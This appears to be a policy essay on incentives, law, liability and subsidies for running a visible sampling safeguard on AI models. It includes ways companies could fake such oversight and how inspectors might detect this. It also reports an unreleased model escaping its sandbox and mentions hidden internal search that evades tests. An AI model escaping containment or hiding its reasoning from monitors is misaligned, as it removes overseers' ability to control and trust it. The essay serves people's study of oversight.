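The safety checks that developers have adopted voluntarily now add about 1 percent to their compute. A visible sampler on every answer would add far more, and a company that was the only one paying for it would fall behind its competitors. A company might still use one if its competitors had to as well, if refusing would cost it more, or if someone else paid.

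### What the EU AI Act requires

If a law made every seller run a sampler, all of them could raise their prices together. Some customers would pay more and others would stop buying, but no seller would be at a disadvantage to another.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

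None of these duties requires a model to compute its answers in a particular way, so a provider could meet them with a single-pass network, a reasoning model or a sampler. The threshold counts only training compute, so a developer that moved compute from training to sampling could fall below it.

Under the Act, the European Commission may request mitigation measures if an official evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. The Act doesn't specify the measures, so they could in principle include an explicit sampler. But the Commission would need a reason to prefer a sampler to a cheaper safeguard, and nobody has yet measured how much hidden search an outer loop prevents. The measure would also bind only that provider.

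A legislator could instead set a performance rule, such as a maximum error rate on safety tests, and leave the method to the developer. Regulators usually prefer this because it encourages developers to find cheaper solutions. Here it would probably encourage them to replace the sampler with a trained network, which passes ordinary tests nearly as well. The argument for prescribing the method therefore depends on the rare, coordinated failures that such tests miss.

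A company could avoid either kind of rule by using a model only in its own laboratories. According to the Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could sell the slow system in Europe and keep a fast one for its own research, where lost speed would be the greatest disadvantage in a race with competitors.

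### A fine of 3 percent of turnover

Even if the Commission demanded a sampler, a company might prefer to pay the fine. The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If inference costs a company 30 percent of its turnover, an overhead of k costs it another (k − 1) × 30 percent. It saves money by complying only while that is less than the fine it expects, so the largest overhead the penalty can support is

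k_max = 1 + q · F / s

where q is the yearly probability of the penalty, F its size as a share of turnover, and s the share of turnover that goes on the inference the rule covers. A certain fine of 3 percent gives 1 + 0.03 / 0.30, or 1.10. A k of 2 would cost 30 percent of turnover, ten times the fine.

Exclusion from the European market is a different kind of threat. We assume that Europe accounts for 20 percent of the company's turnover and inference, and that leaving would reduce its annual profit by 8 percent of total turnover.

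| Penalty | Answers that need the sampler | Largest k it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Certain fine every year | All, worldwide | 1.10 |
| One-in-four chance of the fine each year | All, worldwide | 1.025 |
| Certain fine every year | European answers only | 1.50 |
| Certain fine every year | 1 percent of all answers | 11 |
| Loss of the European market | All, worldwide | 1.27 |
| Loss of the European market | European answers only | 2.33 |

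On these figures, losing the market is 2.7 times as strong a threat as the fine, but it still does not support a k of 3. Above the limit, the company would leave. A start-up that makes no profit in Europe has little to lose by leaving, although its investors may be counting on future sales there. The Commission might also hesitate to cut off a service that hospitals and businesses use every day, and a company that knows this will estimate q at well below 1.

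The fine is a much stronger incentive when the overhead applies to only a small share of actions. A tenfold overhead on the 1 percent of actions with the highest stakes would cost 2.7 percent of turnover, just under the maximum fine. The fine also weighs more on small companies because the maximum is never less than €15 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million that spends the same share of it on inference would accept a k of up to 2 to avoid the maximum fine.

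Both the 3 percent and the €15 million are maximums, however. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so a first offence would probably bring a smaller fine.

### Checking that the search is real

Any rule or contract needs someone to verify that the sampler runs. An inspector could compare the number of tokens a company generates with the number its sampler should need, but a company could pass this check by generating 64 candidates and throwing away 63 at random. It could also run a genuine sampling loop around a network that has already learned the sampler's choices. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the loop adds little in that case.

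A better test would be to run the same questions with and without the loop and measure how much the answers change. A small change would mean most of the selection happens inside the network. The company could still cheat by training the network to do badly without the loop, so the inspector would also need the training records and perhaps the right to retrain a copy.

The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model by technical means, including access to source code. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes more intrusive oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to make every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has already begun working with some, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. These evaluators could run the with-and-without test, though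 none of Amodei's five principles for legislation concerns the method of inference.

Such a law may take time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation on AI has largely stalled. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders support a bill, though the White House may still resist. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

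### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so in theory the company will buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, without anyone having to prescribe a sampler. But a company can lose only what it owns, which weakens this incentive. Suppose a sampler lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The reduction is worth $1 billion a year to the possible victims, but it saves a company that could pay at most $20 billion only $200 million a year. That company would turn down a sampler that cost $500 million a year.

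Compulsory insurance for the full loss would close this gap if insurers charged less to companies that ran samplers, but they would have trouble calculating the discount. To show statistically that the accident rate had fallen from 2 to 1 percent, an insurer would need records from about 2,300 company-years with the sampler and as many without it. In practice it would rely on engineers' judgement, which is one reason major insurers have so far avoided these risks.

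Liability can also discourage companies from keeping a record of the explanations their system considered. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows a court to order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A sampler's log might show that the system considered a dangerous explanation and rejected it, which would help the claimant. A company that never ran a sampler has no such log. Liability would encourage companies to run samplers only if courts or legislators also treated the lack of a record as a fault.

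Companies can also avoid liability by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, passing the risk to business customers by contract, or releasing the weights and arguing that whoever ran the model caused the damage.

### Government as a customer

Verification is easiest when the government buys the system and runs it. The sampler is ordinary code, so an agency could install the network on its own chips, write the sampling loop itself and keep every log. An agency that now spends $10 million a year on inference would spend $50 million of public money at a k of 5. A tax authority or health service that needs to explain its decisions could afford that.

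If a government agency requires samplers in the AI it buys, the supplier can comply by making a special version for the government and selling the fast one to everybody else. The agency could demand that its suppliers use samplers for all their customers, but few would agree. If government contracts brought a company profits worth 1 percent of turnover, they would justify a k of only 1.03 across all its inference. Government purchasing is more useful for funding the engineering and giving other buyers a working product with known costs.

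### What leading developers have given up alone

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, though no law required it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders, who later described a pause in September that came "at a real competitive cost".

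Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on stronger ones, which it describes as an experiment.

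In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much these steps matter. The median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

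The earlier formula, k = g^L, turns these delays into overheads if running prices fall five- to tenfold a year.

| Step | Delay | Overhead with the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, counted in full | 42 days | 1.20 to 1.30 |
| The same step, effect on dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| 14-day wait, effect on automated AI research | About 2 weeks | 1.06 to 1.09 |
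| 60- to 90-day wait, effect on automated AI research | About 2 months | 1.31 to 1.47 |

Amodei wants a law to impose the last of these on every frontier developer and has not adopted it at Anthropic alone. The table suggests that a leading company will accept an overhead of roughly a few percent alone, or 30 percent on the most generous reading, and wants other developers to accept the same overhead if it is any larger. The conversion is rough because price trends from an ordinary market may not hold while AI automates AI research.

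A company's willingness to delay training probably overstates its willingness to accept an inference overhead. A training delay doesn't have to leave chips idle. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would spend the delay on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a real sacrifice. An inference overhead differs from both because it takes chips away from customers every day. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI was so short of capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Doubling the compute per answer would have been much harder for OpenAI then than postponing a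 training run.

Critics of the 14-day wait think it is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving in thick fog near a cliff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay stays small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A company could weaken a sampler rule in the same way, by exempting its older, faster models and using them for most of its work.

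### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

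OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting industry-wide limits on AI models by their perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it would be measured after pretraining and before any later training. Developers would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Each developer would bear the cost of stopping, and its customers would wait longer for better models.

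Verification is the weak point of a cap on pretraining. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that other companies' scores on their own code can't be compared with OpenAI's. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan also warned that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

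The cap would not restrict an explicit sampler either, because a sampler improves the answers without changing the network's perplexity. A developer that had reached the cap could then sell better answers only by training more after pretraining or by computing more per answer, so a sampler might become attractive. But the cap would not favor a sampler with human-readable steps over a reasoning model or a network that searches internally. To do that, an agreement would have to treat visible search more generously, for example by allowing a higher cap for developers whose search passes an inspection, and nobody has proposed this.

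### Free riders, foreign rivals and open weights

Developers might agree on the overhead, but each would prefer that the others pay for it. Suppose there are five developers, and running a sampler costs each of them 10. Each developer that runs one lowers the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth 4 to every developer, including itself. No developer would run a sampler alone, because it would pay 10 for a benefit of 4, even though each would get 20 for its 10 if all five ran one.

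The likely result lies in between. If three developers take part, each pays 10 and gets 12, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each be paying 10 to get 8 and would stop too, so none of the three leaves. The fourth developer has no reason to join, because it already gets 12 without paying and would net only 6 (16 minus 10) as a member.

Members of an agreement may also lose customers to developers outside it, which is called leakage. If each outsider takes business worth 1.5 from every member, each member of a group of three loses 1 instead of gaining 2, because there are two outsiders. The smallest group that works then has four members. If two of the five developers will never join, because a foreign government backs one and the other gives its weights away, no agreement can work.

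In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of these companies similarly write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. According to The Korea Times, Bengio also insists that all companies must comply with future restrictions.

American developers acting together could accept a larger overhead than any of them could alone. Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while the American companies are a few months apart. By the earlier estimate, a six-month lead offsets a k of 2.2 to 3.2, so a common American rule could impose a moderate overhead for some time before Chinese models matched the American companies on cost. But the overhead would use up the lead that Amodei wants to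 keep, and customers who already find cheap Chinese models good enough would leave sooner. Lifland thinks even the whole lead is much too short, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. Amodei also wants coordination with China but would keep export controls on chips in the meantime.

Open-weight models are harder to include because the loop is separate from the network, so anyone who downloads the weights can quickly delete it. Large cloud companies host many of these models, and a rule could bind those hosts, but it would not bind a company that runs the model on its own chips.

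A rule can avoid much of this by applying to the use of a model instead of its developer. A law could require banks, hospitals and power companies to put certain irreversible actions through an inspected guardrail, whichever model proposed them. A Chinese or open-weight model would then have no price advantage for those actions, because the user would pay for the same check with any model. The cost would stay small if the rule covered only a small share of actions. Such a rule wouldn't protect against a developer that is reckless in its own laboratory, and a company could move the regulated work abroad.

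### Competition law

Rivals who agree on anything that raises costs or slows new products may be breaking competition law, even if the agreement is meant to improve safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. In the United States, the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected the argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price because low bids endangered public safety.

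In 1999 the European Commission also approved an agreement that looks more like a shared overhead, in which washing machine makers stopped producing their least efficient models. Prices could rise, but buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. The comparison only partly supports a sampler, because EU law requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, and a customer who pays more for an equally accurate answer gets only a small part of the reduction in catastrophic risk.

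Developers can lower the legal risk by limiting what they agree on. A shared test for hidden search, open to every company, is much safer than an agreement on how fast to train or what to charge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a standards body that could write such a test. A government could lower the risk more reliably by turning the standard into law, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anyone. Steps that a company takes by itself, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, don't create this risk.

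### Public money for LawZero

Subsidies move the cost to taxpayers and need no agreement from competitors. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero of up to CAN$300 million, or US$216 million (LawZero 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (BetaKit 2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin, and computing infrastructure in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. These uses do not include the running costs of a company that adopts the Scientist AI design. LawZero remains a non-profit, a structure it chose to protect its work from market and government pressure.

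This is much more than LawZero had before. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it launched in 2025 with 15 employees and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. Patriquin reports that it has since grown to about 40 employees and could reach 100 within a year. If costs per employee stayed at the launch level, a staff of 100 would spend the grant in about 19 months. Launch spending per employee probably allowed for hiring, so the grant may last longer, but more computing would use it up sooner. Other public schemes are far smaller. The Government of Canada (2025) announced a joint project with the United Kingdom that offers researchers grants of up to $1.8 million and access to computing.

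The grant is small compared with a frontier developer's budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and the whole grant would have covered 11 days of that spending. If OpenAI's compute spending has only tripled since then, the grant would now cover less than four days.

The money is ample, however, to measure k. Training one of LawZero's planned small models, with up to 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens takes at most about 6 × 10^22 operations, at the usual six operations per weight per token. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 42,000 hours, costing about $125,000 at $3 an hour. Even if generating explanations made training ten times as expensive, LawZero could afford dozens of such runs and measure the compute each answer uses.

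OpenAI spent about $2 billion on answering users in 2024. If a government covered the overhead for a service of that size, a k of 2 would cost it $2 billion a year, more than nine times the LawZero grant. A k of 10 on 1 percent of the answers would cost $180 million a year, which a large country could afford.

If the government paid for each token that a sampler generated, companies would run long chains that changed nothing. A fixed payment for each answer that passes the with-and-without test would remove that incentive, but the government would need the same inspectors as a regulator. It would also have to make sure that enough chips were available. A subsidy doesn't give a company with a full data centre room to serve more answers, so the company might decline the money rather than turn customers away.
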